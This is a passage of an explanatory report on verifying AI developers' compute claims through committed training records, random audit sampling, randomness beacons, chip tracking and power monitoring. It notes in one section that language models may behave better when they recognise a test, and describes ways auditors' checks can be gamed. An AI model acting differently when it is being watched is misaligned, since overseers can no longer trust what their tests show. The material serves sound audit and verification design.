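The name rule depends on reliably linking names to real organisations. A developer can easily create new signing keys, and if it registers under a second identity, it gets a second draw. Karamuk and colleagues leave this problem to whoever runs the audit. They plan to use NoCherry for a video benchmark shared among institutions, where each institution gets one node by invitation. Similarly, a regulator dealing with a known company can issue the name itself and accept no other. The servers' lists are a weaker point, because a dishonest server can leave a registration off its list and NoCherry has no public log of all registrations that would show the omission.

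A drawback of repeated audits, even when everybody is honest, is that each new sample from the same committed set reveals more of it. Ten independent audits of 5 per cent each would open about 40 per cent of the records.

### When the auditor commits first

A developer usually commits to records of work it has already done. But an auditor of a system still in use needs to check future work, so the developer has to make the commitment before doing the work.

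deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, considers an AI system that has to keep its failure rate below an agreed limit. The auditor could test it with specially prepared tasks, but language models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. The proposal is to sample ordinary work instead. Before the first task arrives, the auditor picks at random which future tasks it will examine (the 12th, the 40th and so on) and publishes a commitment to that list. The system then handles every task as usual. Afterwards an independent party judges how the system did on the listed tasks, and the auditor reveals the list.

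The commitment keeps the list of tasks secret and fixed, so the system can't behave differently on those tasks and the auditor can't drop embarrassing ones afterwards. Whoever is under audit must not learn the selection while they can still change what the auditor will see. If the log is finished, the developer therefore fixes it before the auditor makes the selection, but if the system is still running, the auditor fixes the selection first and keeps it secret.

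In simulations, deVadoss set the failure limit at 5 per cent and passed a system if it failed at most 11 of 400 sampled tasks. The simulated system's true failure rate was 6 per cent, but it failed 60 per cent less often on tasks it recognised as tests. Its probability of passing was 0.743 if it recognised every test, 0.087 if it recognised half of them, and 0.002 with the sealed sample. deVadoss assumed the failure rates and tested no real model.

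The secret list is also a weakness, because an auditor who knows it could leak it to the developer. With NoCherry, nobody knows the sample until the beacon issues its value. The calculation also assumes that the auditor picked the tasks at random, which a commitment can't prove. deVadoss adds that the system must not detect that anyone is judging its work, and that the judge must be independent of the company running the system.

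### Records outside the committed set

The main objection to sampling is that the sample is drawn only from the committed records, so it cannot include training that the developer never logged. A larger sample doesn't solve this, because even if the developer opened all 10,000 records, the verifier would know nothing about the missing ones.

A related objection is that records may have been false from the start. A replay may expose an invented training segment, but the verifier can't replay a compute entry that lists 1,000 chips as running for two and a half hours. Opening that entry shows only that the developer hasn't changed it since the records were fixed.

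Karamuk and colleagues accept the first objection and rely on outside evidence to answer it. Several groups have proposed ways to collect such evidence from the records themselves, the chips, the network cables or the power supply, but most of these proposals are still designs. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states can't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort.

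### Chained records and early commitments

The easiest response is to make the records depend on one another. *ReplayAudit* links the record of each training step to the others by hash, which fixes their order. Once the chain is sealed, the developer can't remove a step from the middle or move it without breaking the links. The records also fix the training settings, batches and model states, so a replay can test whether one step leads to the next.

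According to the paper, a valid hash doesn't show that the computation took place or what happened before a given checkpoint. A chain can expose a gap in the run it describes, but it can't reveal a separate run that has no chain.

Committing early makes records harder to invent. A developer that commits only when the run is over has had months to write a false log. Shavit suggests committing to the settings and training batches at the start, before the developer can know what weights they will produce. To fake such a log, it would have to choose false batches that lead to weights nobody has seen yet. This is harder to do for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data during the run. That is a serious gap, since California's compute count includes reinforcement learning.

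Researchers don't yet know how hard it is to fake a log that passes replay. Shavit defines the goal as a protocol under which a convincing fake would take so much computing that cheating becomes impractical, even for a developer willing to use more computing than the original run did. In 2023 nobody had such a protocol, and the existing checks relied on rules of thumb.

### Chip inventories and chip logs

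A developer can leave a run out of its log but still needs chips to carry it out, so Shavit proposed the chip directory and the hashes stored on chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at the required level of precision, so an international body could plausibly count what they produced. It would then follow each chip through cutting and packaging to its first owner, and record later sales. If chips went missing on the way, the last holder would be responsible for them.

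The chips have to log their hashes at random moments for the same reason that deVadoss's auditor hides its list. If the developer knew when a chip would log a hash, it could load different weights beforehand. Inspectors would read the hashes, compare each sampled chip's serial number with the directory, and look for signs of tampering. The developer would have to account for hashes from small runs too, because a hash alone doesn't show how large the run was.

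The number of inspections depends mostly on how small a stretch of training the verifier wants to catch. Shavit takes an owner of 100,000 H100 chips, each logging a hash about once in ten days, and calculates how many inspections give a 90 per cent chance of catching a stretch of training within 30 days of its end. It takes about 60 chip inspections a year to catch 1.27 × 10^26 operations, a little over the American threshold, and about 770 to catch 9.9 × 10^24. The developer in the example has to hide slightly more than the smaller amount, so catching it would mean inspecting fewer than one chip in a hundred each year, which seems manageable.

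The rest of the plan is much less certain to work, and Shavit presents it as a high-level design with open problems. The same chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, which the logging software can't easily distinguish from training. Some chips would have to be exempt, at least at first, and the guarantee would cover only the others.

The directory doesn't exist either, though outsiders have pieced together part of one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. But Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15 per cent of the chips. It looked only for large sites and worked from public sources,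 so a treaty body with legal powers could presumably do better.

Small sites are the hardest to find, as undeclared sites are for nuclear inspectors. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably spot data centres above ten megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At the rate Shavit assumes, 10,000 H100s would take 116 days to perform 10^26 operations, and twelve days to perform the 10^25 that the example developer has to hide. Real runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed, but a site near the limit of satellite detection could still do all the hidden work in a few weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks. Their paper analyses other people's proposals and does not test any of them.

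### Instruments on cables and power supplies

The verifier could install instruments at a data centre it knows about, so that a record is made whether or not the developer wants one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The device hashes everything that passes and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer keeps the data. The verifier can later challenge any hash, and the developer must then produce the matching data in a secure facility that checks it without showing it to the verifier.

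In every scheme described so far except Shavit's chip logs, the developer decides what goes into the committed set. Here a device that both sides can monitor does it, so the developer can't simply leave something out. Most of the design is there because neither side trusts the other's electronics. Passive optical splitters copy the light in the cables, so each party can watch what the other's equipment sends. When the device needs random numbers, each party commits to a value, both reveal their values, and the device combines them, so neither party can control the result.

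The cables at the edge of a data centre carry only what goes in and out, so they give indirect evidence of what happens inside. The developer could still do an undeclared run there. The design aims to stop the developer from getting the results out, but it doesn't fully succeed yet. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days, unless verifiers learn to reproduce model outputs exactly. They also assume that someone physically guards the building against other ways of getting data out, and they don't address undeclared data centres. They have simulated part of the system in software, but nobody has built the device, and they say the setup still needs empirical validation.

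The only real measurements come from power supplies. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a clamp-on probe to record the supply current of a single Nvidia H200 chip for 23.4 hours. In this test, the operator declares that the chip only answers queries or sits idle. A detector trained on those two activities flags anything else, so the verifier doesn't need examples of forbidden training.

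Kimpson tried five ways of disguising training, and the detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained it. In a day of recordings with short bursts of training hidden among the declared work, the detector caught all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if that rate held across 10,000 chips, the verifier would get about 27,000 false alarms a day.

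The detector depends on a clean recording of the declared work. When the recording left out idle time, the detector raised an alarm during 99.97 per cent of honest idling, so the error was obvious. When the recording contained training, the detector could miss hidden training without raising false alarms on honest work, so the verifier had no warning. Testing the detector on known training exposes some failures of this kind, but not all.

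Kimpson didn't test an operator that adapts its disguise to the detector, and the model on the chip had only 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The declared work was also never training. The developer in the example declares a large training run but hides how much training it did, so this experiment doesn't show whether the supply current would reveal the hidden training.

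## Where the random draw comes from

The protocol for drawing a sample needs a random value that nobody knew when the developer committed. NoCherry takes it from a public beacon, but the parties could also flip a coin together, use a stock price or let the verifier choose. The source matters because parties other than the developer may also want to cheat. Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues point out in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (2019) that an auditor who secretly controls the sample can, with an insider's help, find too few faults or too many.

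A good source of randomness for an audit of training records has four properties:

- Nobody can predict the value before the developer has committed.
- Neither side can steer the value, even by choosing between two possible ones.
- Only one value is valid for the agreed draw, so nobody can ask for another.
- People who took no part can later check that the value is genuine and that it selects the records the developer opened.

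The parties also have to agree in advance how they will use the value. Kelsey and colleagues recommend fixing the beacon, the exact time, the set to sample from, the sample size, the program that turns the value into a selection, and what happens if no value appears. If they leave the time open, someone can search past values for one that suits them. NoCherry's beacon issues 28,800 values a day. In the running example, with 100 bad records among 10,000 and 500 openings, about 166 of those values would select only clean records. For users who publish no plan in advance, Kelsey and colleagues therefore recommend a default time of noon UTC, if possible on the first of the month.

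### Challenges the developer computes itself

The easiest option, which needs no outsiders, is for the developer to hash its own commitment and use the result as the random value. Cryptographers call this the Fiat-Shamir method, after Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, and use it in many kinds of proof to replace the verifier's live questions. Anyone can check the value by repeating the calculation.

The developer learns the value before anyone else has seen the commitment. If the sample contains a bad record, the developer can change one salt and try again. Nobody else sees the discarded attempts, so a rule against repeated registration doesn't prevent this.

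Suppose 1 per cent of the records are bad and the hash picks *m* records independently, so that the same record can come up twice. The expected number of commitments before the developer gets a clean sample is:

```
chance that one opening is clean           0.99
chance that all m openings are clean       0.99^m
expected commitments for a clean sample    1 / 0.99^m

for m = 459:   0.99^459 = 0.0099
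               1 / 0.0099 = about 100 commitments
```

Opening 459 records gives a 99 per cent chance of catching a developer that can't predict the random value. If the developer computes the value itself, it can retry until the 459 records include no bad ones, which takes about 100 attempts. It already knows which records are bad, so it doesn't have to replay anything. For each attempt, it recomputes 15 hashes in the tree and then draws records until it meets a bad one, on average after about 100 draws. On the laptop that Karamuk and colleagues used, the search would take well under a second.

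More openings make the search harder. To push the expected number of commitments up to 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, the verifier needs:

```
1 / 0.99^m = 2^64
m = 64 × ln 2 / (−ln 0.99)
  = 44.3614 / 0.0100503
  = 4,413.9, rounded up to 4,414 openings
```

One machine making a million attempts per second would take about 585,000 years to do this, and a million such machines would take about seven months. Each additional 69 records opened doubles the work.

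This security requires nearly ten times as many openings. In the running example, the 4,414 draws would select about 3,570 different records, because some would be drawn more than once. The verifier would see more than a third of the log, and replaying that much would take about 3.2 × 10^25 operations. If only ten of the 10,000 records were bad, the developer would have to open nearly 99 per cent of the log to make cheating equally hard.

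The Fiat-Shamir method works well in proofs where a false claim has a negligible chance of passing on any single attempt, so it is poorly suited to a spot check that a cheater has a one-in-a-hundred chance of passing.

### The verifier's own draw

A verifier can avoid this problem by waiting for the commitment and then picking records with its own random number generator. If it kept the choice secret until then, it needs no further assurance, because it knows how it made the draw.

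Outsiders see only a list of record numbers, so they can't tell a random list from one that the verifier and the developer agreed on privately. Karamuk and colleagues make this objection to TRUCE, a system for private AI benchmarks in which the auditor samples the items to open. The verifier could commit to its random seed before the developer commits to its records, and reveal the seed later. That would prove that the verifier didn't change the seed after seeing the developer's commitment, but not that it chose the seed at random or kept it from the developer. A developer with a leaked seed could still search for a clean sample.

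An honest verifier also has a reason to care where the random draw comes from. *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, a project page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists as one of the project's goals preventing auditors from biasing selections "(or being accused of it)". A developer that fails an audit has a motive to make that accusation, and a regulator that made the draw privately can't disprove it.

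### Flipping a coin together

Two parties who distrust each other can generate the value jointly. Each secretly picks a number from 0 to 9,999 and publishes a commitment to it. After both commitments are published, they reveal the numbers, add them and keep the last four digits of the sum. If the developer picked 7,312 and the verifier picked 4,905, the sum is 12,217 and the result is 2,217. In practice, the numbers would have dozens of digits. The result is random if at least one party picked its number at random and kept it secret until the reveal, whatever the other party did.

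But one party has to reveal its number last. If the verifier reveals first, the developer can work out the sample before showing its own number. If the developer doesn't like the sample, it can say that its computer crashed and ask to start again, which gives it a second draw.

Counting the developer's silence as a failed audit fixes this. The verifier can't steer the draw by refusing either, because it reveals its number before it knows the outcome. The opposite order is worse, because the verifier could abandon draws it disliked, and it is hard to see who would penalize it for doing so.

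Outsiders can check that both numbers match their commitments, but not that the parties chose them independently. Parties working together could agree on numbers that select only clean records. A joint coin flip therefore works better between two hostile governments than between a developer and a regulator that the public suspects of being too friendly with it.

### Prices and other published numbers

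The parties can also name a future public number that neither of them controls. Karamuk and colleagues cite RFC 3797, a 2004 procedure for picking committee members at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The organisers publish the pool of candidates and announce which future public random inputs they will use, so anyone can repeat the selection once those inputs are known.

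A stock index is one possible input. *NIST Randomness Beacon* (Isaacson, 2013), a post to a cryptography mailing list, mentions people hashing the closing value of the Dow Jones Industrial Average. This value is public, and nobody can reliably predict it to the last cent.

Traders can influence it, though, and a change of one cent produces a completely different hash. If an accomplice could move the index to any of ten neighbouring values, the developer in the running example could pick the best of ten samples, and its chance of escape would rise from 0.6 to about 5.6 per cent. Moving a major index so precisely would be difficult, but moving the price of a thinly traded share would be much easier.

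Combining several inputs helps only if nobody can influence the one that comes out last, because the others are already known by then. The parties also have to specify which source to use, how to round its figures and how to treat later corrections, or the loser will argue that they used the wrong figure.

### A beacon with one operator

NIST runs a beacon that the parties can use instead of finding suitable numbers themselves. According to NIST, it posts 512 random bits every 60 seconds, each block with a sequence number, a time and a signature. Each block also includes the hash of the previous one, so even NIST can't change an old value without detection.

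The chain protects past values, but it can't show that a new value was random. Kelsey and colleagues describe what an attacker who controls the beacon's software could do. The attacker could replace the random input with an encrypted counter, which looks random to everyone except an accomplice who has the key. The attacker could also produce many candidate blocks and publish the one they prefer. If the signing hardware makes about a million signatures a minute, the attacker has about a million candidates to choose from. An attacker helping the developer in the running example would need about 170, which the hardware could sign in about a hundredth of a second.

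The operator can limit how fast the hardware signs, or insert outside values that nobody knew earlier, so that it can't compute blocks far ahead. But Isaacson objected in 2013 that the beacon makes NIST a trusted third party, and these measures reduce the need to trust NIST without removing it. A Chinese developer under an international treaty would have good reason to refuse a draw run by an American agency.

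Kelsey and colleagues also explain how to combine two beacons, and they compare the result to a secure coin toss. Each beacon commits in one block to a value that it reveals in the next, and the user hashes the two values together. The outcome is good if either operator is honest. But the user abandons the attempt if a value is missing, so a dishonest operator could wait for the other's value and then cancel the draw by withholding its own. A coin flip between two people has the same weakness, though with beacons everyone would see that a value was missing. The draft was still under development in January 2025, according to its publication page.

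### A beacon with many operators

NoCherry uses drand, beacon software that a group called the League of Entropy runs jointly. Its members have included Protocol Labs, Kudelski Security and the Swiss university EPFL, according to Cloudflare's *League of Entropy*. (Cloudflare is a member too.)

drand's *Cryptography* explains how the operators produce one value together. At the start, they create a signing key that none of them ever holds in full, and each keeps a share. In every round, each operator signs the round number with its share. Once enough operators have done so, anyone can combine their partial signatures into a group signature, and the hash of that signature is the random value.

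The result is the same whichever operators sign. Suppose there are three operators, any two of whom are enough, and the key is 5. The shares are points on the line 5 + 3*x*, so they are 8, 11 and 14. Any two points determine the line, and the key is its height at zero. To sign a round, each operator multiplies its share by P, a point on an elliptic curve that depends only on the round number:

```
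partial signatures:   8P,  11P,  14P

operators 1 and 2:    2 × 8P − 11P       = 5P
operators 1 and 3:    (3 × 8P − 14P) / 2 = 5P
operators 2 and 3:    3 × 11P − 2 × 14P  = 5P
```

Every pair gets 5P without revealing its shares. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can work out the key from 5P. An operator that dislikes the coming value can refuse to sign, but the value stays the same if enough others sign, which removes the last-mover problem.

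The League of Entropy's random values are vulnerable to collusion. *quicknet is live on the League of Entropy mainnet* (Romailler, 2023) reports that 12 of 22 nodes were enough to produce a value in October 2023. drand's *Join us as a partner!* counts 15 independent organisations in the League. If some run more than one node, fewer than 12 organisations might be enough.

A group below the threshold learns nothing about future values, but one that reaches it can compute all of them, though drand's *Security Model* says it still can't change any. That limit does little to protect an audit, because a developer that knows the value in advance can try new salts until its commitment and that value together select only clean records. Nobody else would notice, and the developer would be in the same position as one that computes its own challenge.

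drand's recommended precaution is to give the operators new shares often, so that a thief who has stolen only a few has to start again. This doesn't help after a thief has held enough shares at once. As Romailler points out, such a thief can compute the whole key, and the new shares belong to the same key. The operators would have to create a new one.

An attacker that takes half the nodes offline could also become the missing signer and see a value before everyone else, or delay it. NoCherry stops accepting commitments before the scheduled time of the round, so this advantage should come too late to help the developer. If a value is late, the parties should wait for it rather than switch to another round, because switching would give them a new draw. Such delays seem to be rare. Karamuk and colleagues followed 240 rounds at two public relays and found that no value appeared early or more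 than 1.65 seconds late.

### Quantum randomness from CURBy

The Colorado University Randomness Beacon (CURBy) gets its randomness from repeated measurements of pairs of entangled photons at two places. The results at the two places are correlated more strongly than any plan fixed beforehand could explain, so nobody could have written them down in advance. NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder created CURBy as a free public service and described it in *Nature* in June 2025.

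The two places are 110 metres apart, according to Nature Asia (2025). Over 40 days the beacon succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, or roughly one value every eight minutes. That is much slower than drand but fast enough for an audit. The operators record each step in public hash chains. Peter Brown, who wrote a commentary for *Nature*, said that an outsider would have to falsify the measurement records and the hash chains at several sites at once to tamper with an output unnoticed.

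NIST's project page says that experiments of this kind give assurance to the people who run them. Everyone else relies on the published records and on the order in which the operators made them. According to Karamuk and colleagues, CURBy commits to its measurements before a drand value determines how to process them, so the operators can't choose measurements to suit the processing. CURBy therefore still depends partly on drand.

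Gautam Kavuri, one of its developers, told IEEE Spectrum that resistance to tampering matters more as the stakes rise. He is surely right, but for training records, better evidence that the log is complete would probably improve the audit more than a better source of randomness would.

### Bias in Ethereum's RANDAO

Some public values are unsafe to use because a participant can influence them. One is RANDAO, the random value that the blockchain Ethereum uses to decide who may add the next blocks of transactions. Ethereum gives each 12-second slot to one participant, the proposer, and each new block mixes the proposer's signature into RANDAO. The proposer can't choose its signature, but it can change RANDAO by skipping its block.

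Whoever has the last slot of an epoch can therefore compute the final value with and without their block and pick the one they prefer. Someone with the last *k* slots can choose from 2^*k* values. They lose the reward for each block they skip.

Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, calculated how much a proposer could gain by using this power to win more slots. A participant's chance of getting a slot depends on its stake, the currency it has locked up as a deposit. With the best possible strategy, a participant with 20 per cent of the total stake would propose in 20.68 per cent of slots instead of 20, and one with 5 per cent would propose in 5.048 per cent.

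These gains are small, but in an audit the manipulator also stands to gain a clean sample. In the running example, control of the last two slots raises the chance of a clean sample from 0.6 to about 2.3 per cent, and control of the last five raises it to about 17 per cent. A participant with 20 per cent of the stake gets the last five slots in one epoch out of 3,125, or about once every two weeks. The proposers are known in advance, so if the developer could choose when to commit, it could wait for such an epoch. It wouldn't need any stake of its own, because it could buy a proposer's influence. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain? (2025)* presents a working contract through which a proposer can auction its influence over RANDAO.

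*RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) extends the analysis to profits from choosing and ordering transactions. In its models, the incentive to manipulate grows if a skipped block's rewards partly pass to the next block, or if consecutive blocks are worth more than the same number of separate ones. Longer epochs reduce the gains, and penalties for skipping blocks near the end of an epoch can make honesty the best strategy, or very nearly the best. But the models cover rewards available on Ethereum, and a penalty large enough to cancel those might not deter a developer that would lose far more by failing an audit. Karamuk and colleagues reject RANDAO as a source for NoCherry because the last proposers can bias it.

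### A public beacon or a regulator's own draw

Where a trusted regulator already exists, it can draw the sample itself, without drand or registration servers that accept commitments only within a few seconds. It can receive the commitment on Monday and draw the sample on Tuesday, and because it already holds the commitment, the developer can't abandon the draw unnoticed. The regulator can also keep the selection secret until its inspectors arrive, whereas a public beacon reveals the selection to the developer and the verifier at the same time. This does no harm when the records are fixed, but it could spoil a surprise inspection of chips.

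A beacon is better when the people who rely on the result don't all trust the same verifier. Two governments in a treaty could both accept a drand value without having to trust each other's dice rolls. A court could recheck the selection years later. Using a beacon also protects the developer from a hostile regulator and an honest regulator from accusations of bias. Several verifiers can rely on one sample instead of each drawing its own, so the developer reveals less of its log.

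For most confidential audits, though, the beacon has limited benefit. Outsiders can confirm that it selected record 512, but if the record is secret, they have to trust the regulator's report that it passed. A corrupt regulator could still lie about the result, even if it couldn't rig the draw. The beacon is therefore most useful when the distrustful parties can also inspect the opened records or have someone they trust do so. If everyone already trusts the regulator to judge the records, the regulator's own draw is good enough.

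The parties can also combine a secret number from the regulator with the beacon's value. The regulator commits to its number before the developer commits to its records, and reveals it after the beacon has issued its value. A hash of the developer's commitment, the secret number and the beacon's value then determines the sample, which the developer can't predict unless both the regulator and the beacon fail. The regulator could still refuse to reveal its number. Everyone would see the refusal, but the parties need a rule for handling it.

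| Source | Can the developer know the value before it commits? | Can anyone steer it? | Is there only one valid value? | Can outsiders recheck it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the developer's own commitment | Yes, in effect: it can test commitments privately | The developer, by trying again | One per commitment, but unlimited commitments | Yes, but not the discarded attempts |
| Verifier's private draw | Only if the verifier leaks it | The verifier | No | No |
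| Joint coin flip | Only if the verifier leaks its number | Whoever reveals last, if refusal is free | Yes, once both have revealed | Partly: collusion leaves no trace |
| Stock price | Not to the last cent | Large traders, slightly | Yes, if the exact figure is agreed | Yes |
| NIST beacon | Only with an insider's help | An insider | Yes, if the operator is honest | The signature and chain, but not the randomness |
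| drand | Only if enough operators collude | No | Yes | Yes |
| CURBy | Only with tampering at several points | Only with tampering at several points | Yes, if the records are honest | The records, but not the measurements themselves |
| RANDAO | Partly, with help from the last proposers | The last proposers, among 2^*k* values | Yes, once the epoch ends | Yes, but not the motive for a skipped block |

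## How many records must be opened

If only one of the 10,000 records is bad, a random sample of 500 will still miss it 95 per cent of the time. How many records a verifier needs to open depends mainly on how many would have to be bad for the claim to be false. People who audit elections or test herds for disease have the same problem, and they have worked out most of the arithmetic.

### The detection formula

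Call the number of records N, the number of bad ones K and the number opened n. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n records out of N, and a uniform draw makes them all equally likely. In C(N − K, n) of them, every chosen record is clean. So:

```
chance of missing every bad record  =  C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)
detection probability               =  1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)
```

With four records, one of them bad, there are six possible pairs to open. Three of the pairs don't include the bad record, so opening two records at random catches it half the time.

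Suppose an auditor opens n records at random, one by one, from a log of N records, K of which are bad. The first is clean with probability (N − K)/N. If it is clean, the next is clean with probability (N − K − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying these n fractions gives the chance of missing every bad record. If the sample is a small part of the log, each fraction is close to 1 − f, where f is the share of bad records, so the probability of finding at least one bad record is roughly 1 − (1 − f)^n. With 100 bad records out of 10,000 and 500 openings, the exact probability is 99.42 per cent and the approximation gives 99.34 per cent.

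The approximation is a little low because it allows for drawing the same record twice, which would waste an opening. The error becomes large when the sample is most of the log. With one bad record in a log of 10,000 and 9,500 openings, the true detection probability is 95 per cent, but the approximation gives 61 per cent.

Karamuk and colleagues also offer a mode in which the number of openings varies. It uses the beacon's value to select each record independently with probability p, so the chance of opening at least one of K bad records is 1 − (1 − p)^K. The two modes usually have similar detection probabilities, but they differ for small logs. With 100 records, half of them bad, and a sampling rate of 1 per cent, opening exactly one record finds a bad one 50 per cent of the time. The independent mode finds one only 39.5 per cent of the time, largely because it often selects no records.

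K counts the records that would fail the check, which can be more than the developer altered. *ReplayAudit* replays each selected step from the last saved checkpoint, so an altered step also makes later steps fail, up to the next checkpoint. In its simulations of a 200-step run with ten openings, skipping a single step made 2, 39 or 47 steps fail, depending on which step was skipped, and the corresponding detection probabilities were 9.8, 89.2 and 93.6 per cent.

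### Sample sizes for 10,000 records

After an election, officials can count the paper ballots by hand in a random sample of precincts (local voting districts) and compare them with the electronic totals. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, give these officials a sample-size formula that needs only a hand-held calculator. If α is the chance of missing that the auditor will accept, then:

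```
n = (N − (K − 1)/2) × (1 − α^(1/K)),   rounded up

for N = 10,000, K = 100 and α = 0.05:
n = 9,950.5 × (1 − 0.05^0.01)
  = 9,950.5 × 0.029513
  = 293.7, rounded up to 294
```

They prove that the result is never too small. In their tests with up to 10,000 objects, it was never more than one too large. The figures below come from the exact formula.

| Bad records out of 10,000 | Clean openings for 95% detection | Clean openings for 99% detection |
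|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 26 | 39 |
| 500 | 59 | 90 |
| 100 | 294 | 448 |
| 10 | 2,588 | 3,689 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 9,900 |

Raising the detection probability from 95 to 99 per cent takes about 50 per cent more openings when there are many bad records. The number of bad records matters much more. If there is only one, the detection probability equals the share of the log that the developer opens, and no sampling plan improves on that.

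A rule that samples a fixed percentage therefore makes little sense. Aslam and colleagues criticise such rules, which some American states use for elections (California's figure was 1 per cent). In the running example, a 1 per cent sample would almost certainly catch a developer with 1,112 bad records, but would miss a developer with only ten about nine times out of ten.

### Why the length of the log matters little

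If the share of bad records stays at 1 per cent, the sample needed for 95 per cent detection hardly changes as the log gets longer:

| Records in the log | Bad records | Openings for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 155 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 298 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 299 |

Aslam and colleagues compare this to sand in which a small share of the grains are black and evenly mixed in. A handful is enough to find a black grain, whether the sand comes from a cup or a beach. Each opening has about a 1 per cent chance of hitting a bad record, however long the log is. Short logs need somewhat fewer openings because the sample uses up a noticeable part of the log, but the fraction opened is much larger. The top row shows a 200-step run, the size that *ReplayAudit* studied, and its auditor would need to check more than three-quarters of it.

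For the longer logs, the verifier can use a rule of thumb called the rule of three. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one bad record, it should open enough records to expect three bad ones among them. If 1 per cent of the records are bad, that means opening 300. The number three comes from solving (1 − f)^n = 0.05, where f is the share of bad records and n is the number opened. For small f, n is approximately ln 20 / f, and ln 20 is 2.996.

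The rule also works backwards. After n openings without a failure, the verifier can say with 95 per cent confidence that the share of bad records is below 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this version to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials with more than 30 patients and no recorded cases of a side effect. For 500 clean openings, 3/n is 0.6 per cent, or 60 of the 10,000 records. The exact formula rules out 59 or more, so the shortcut is very accurate here. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also warns against concluding from zero observed cases that a drug never causes the side effect. Similarly, 500 clean openings don't show that every record is good, since they are compatible with 30 bad ones.

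### What 95 per cent confidence means

The 95 per cent describes how often the sampling procedure works. If 100 or more of the records were bad, 95 out of 100 random samples of 294 would include at least one of them. This assumes that the developer couldn't predict the sample or secretly redraw it.

The 95 per cent figure is neither the share of records that are good nor the probability that the developer's claim is true, which also depends on what the verifier believed beforehand. Suppose there are either no bad records or exactly 100, and all 294 openings pass. A verifier that started with even odds should then put the chance of 100 bad records at 4.7 per cent, while one that started 90 per cent sure that there were 100 bad records should still put it at 31 per cent.

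The figure also applies only to the number of bad records the verifier designed the sample to detect. With ten bad records instead of 100, the same 294 openings would miss all of them 74 per cent of the time. The developer would then pass an audit that followed its rules, and ten bad records may or may not be enough to hide something important.

Finding one bad record doesn't prove that there are 100. If only 50 were bad, 294 openings would still find at least one of them about 78 per cent of the time. Aslam and colleagues treat their election audit test as one-sided for this reason. A clean sample lets officials confirm the winner, but a bad precinct leads to a wider investigation, since the fault may be too small to have changed the result.

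### From a compute claim to a number of bad records

So far we have assumed a value for K. In an election, officials can work it out from the winner's margin. Aslam and colleagues use a method from Dopp and Stenger, who assume that a cheat wouldn't dare to change more than 20 per cent of the votes in any precinct. Moving 20 per cent of the votes from one candidate to the other changes the gap between them by 40 per cent of that precinct's votes. If the winner leads by 1 per cent across 400 equal precincts, a cheat must have corrupted at least 1/40 of them, or ten precincts, to change the result. The officials then choose a sample large enough to detect cheating in ten precincts.

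For the developer's claim, the margin is the distance to the legal threshold, here 10^25 operations. If no record can hide more operations than it lists, the developer again needs at least 1,112 bad records, and opening 26 records gives the verifier a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of them. At the speed Shavit assumes, replaying 26 records would take 65 hours on a thousand chips.

Many more records must be opened if a single record can hide more work, because a developer that wants to avoid detection will put the hidden work in as few records as possible.

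| Most operations a record can really contain | Fewest bad records needed | Openings for 95% detection | Openings for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the number listed | 1,112 | 26 | 39 |
| 10 times | 124 | 238 | 363 |
| 100 times | 12 | 2,209 | 3,186 |
| No limit | 1 | 9,500 | 9,900 |

No small sample works for the case in the last row. A developer could log half the run honestly, stop logging while it performs 10^25 more operations, and then log the rest honestly. Only the record that spans the gap would fail a replay. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes attacks like this, whose discrepancies appear only at rare transition points, and says random sampling is unlikely to find them. To catch this, a verifier would do better to look for sudden jumps in the weights.

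Hardware is the most promising source of a limit on what a record can hide. The 2025 report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats computing capacity as a number of chips available for a certain time, and calls tracking how they spend that time compute accounting. Suppose a record lists 1,000 chips that ran for five hours at half their maximum speed. If the number of chips and the hours are right, the record can't contain more than twice the operations it lists, which is the limit that leads to 26 openings. If the developer used 10,000 chips, the record could contain 20 times what it lists, so relying on the small sample requires good outside evidence about the chips.

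The developer could also spread the hidden work thinly over the whole log. Aslam and colleagues mention that recounts in New Hampshire typically differed from the machine counts by 0.5 to 1 per cent, so a cheat's changes might look like ordinary error if they were no larger than that. If the check on training records lets each one be 1 per cent out, the developer can hide 9 × 10^23 operations without any record failing. It then needs only 1,022 bad records to hide the rest, and the verifier needs 28 openings instead of 26, which is a harmless increase. But if the check lets each record be 11.2 per cent out, the developer can hide the full 10^25 operations with no bad records.

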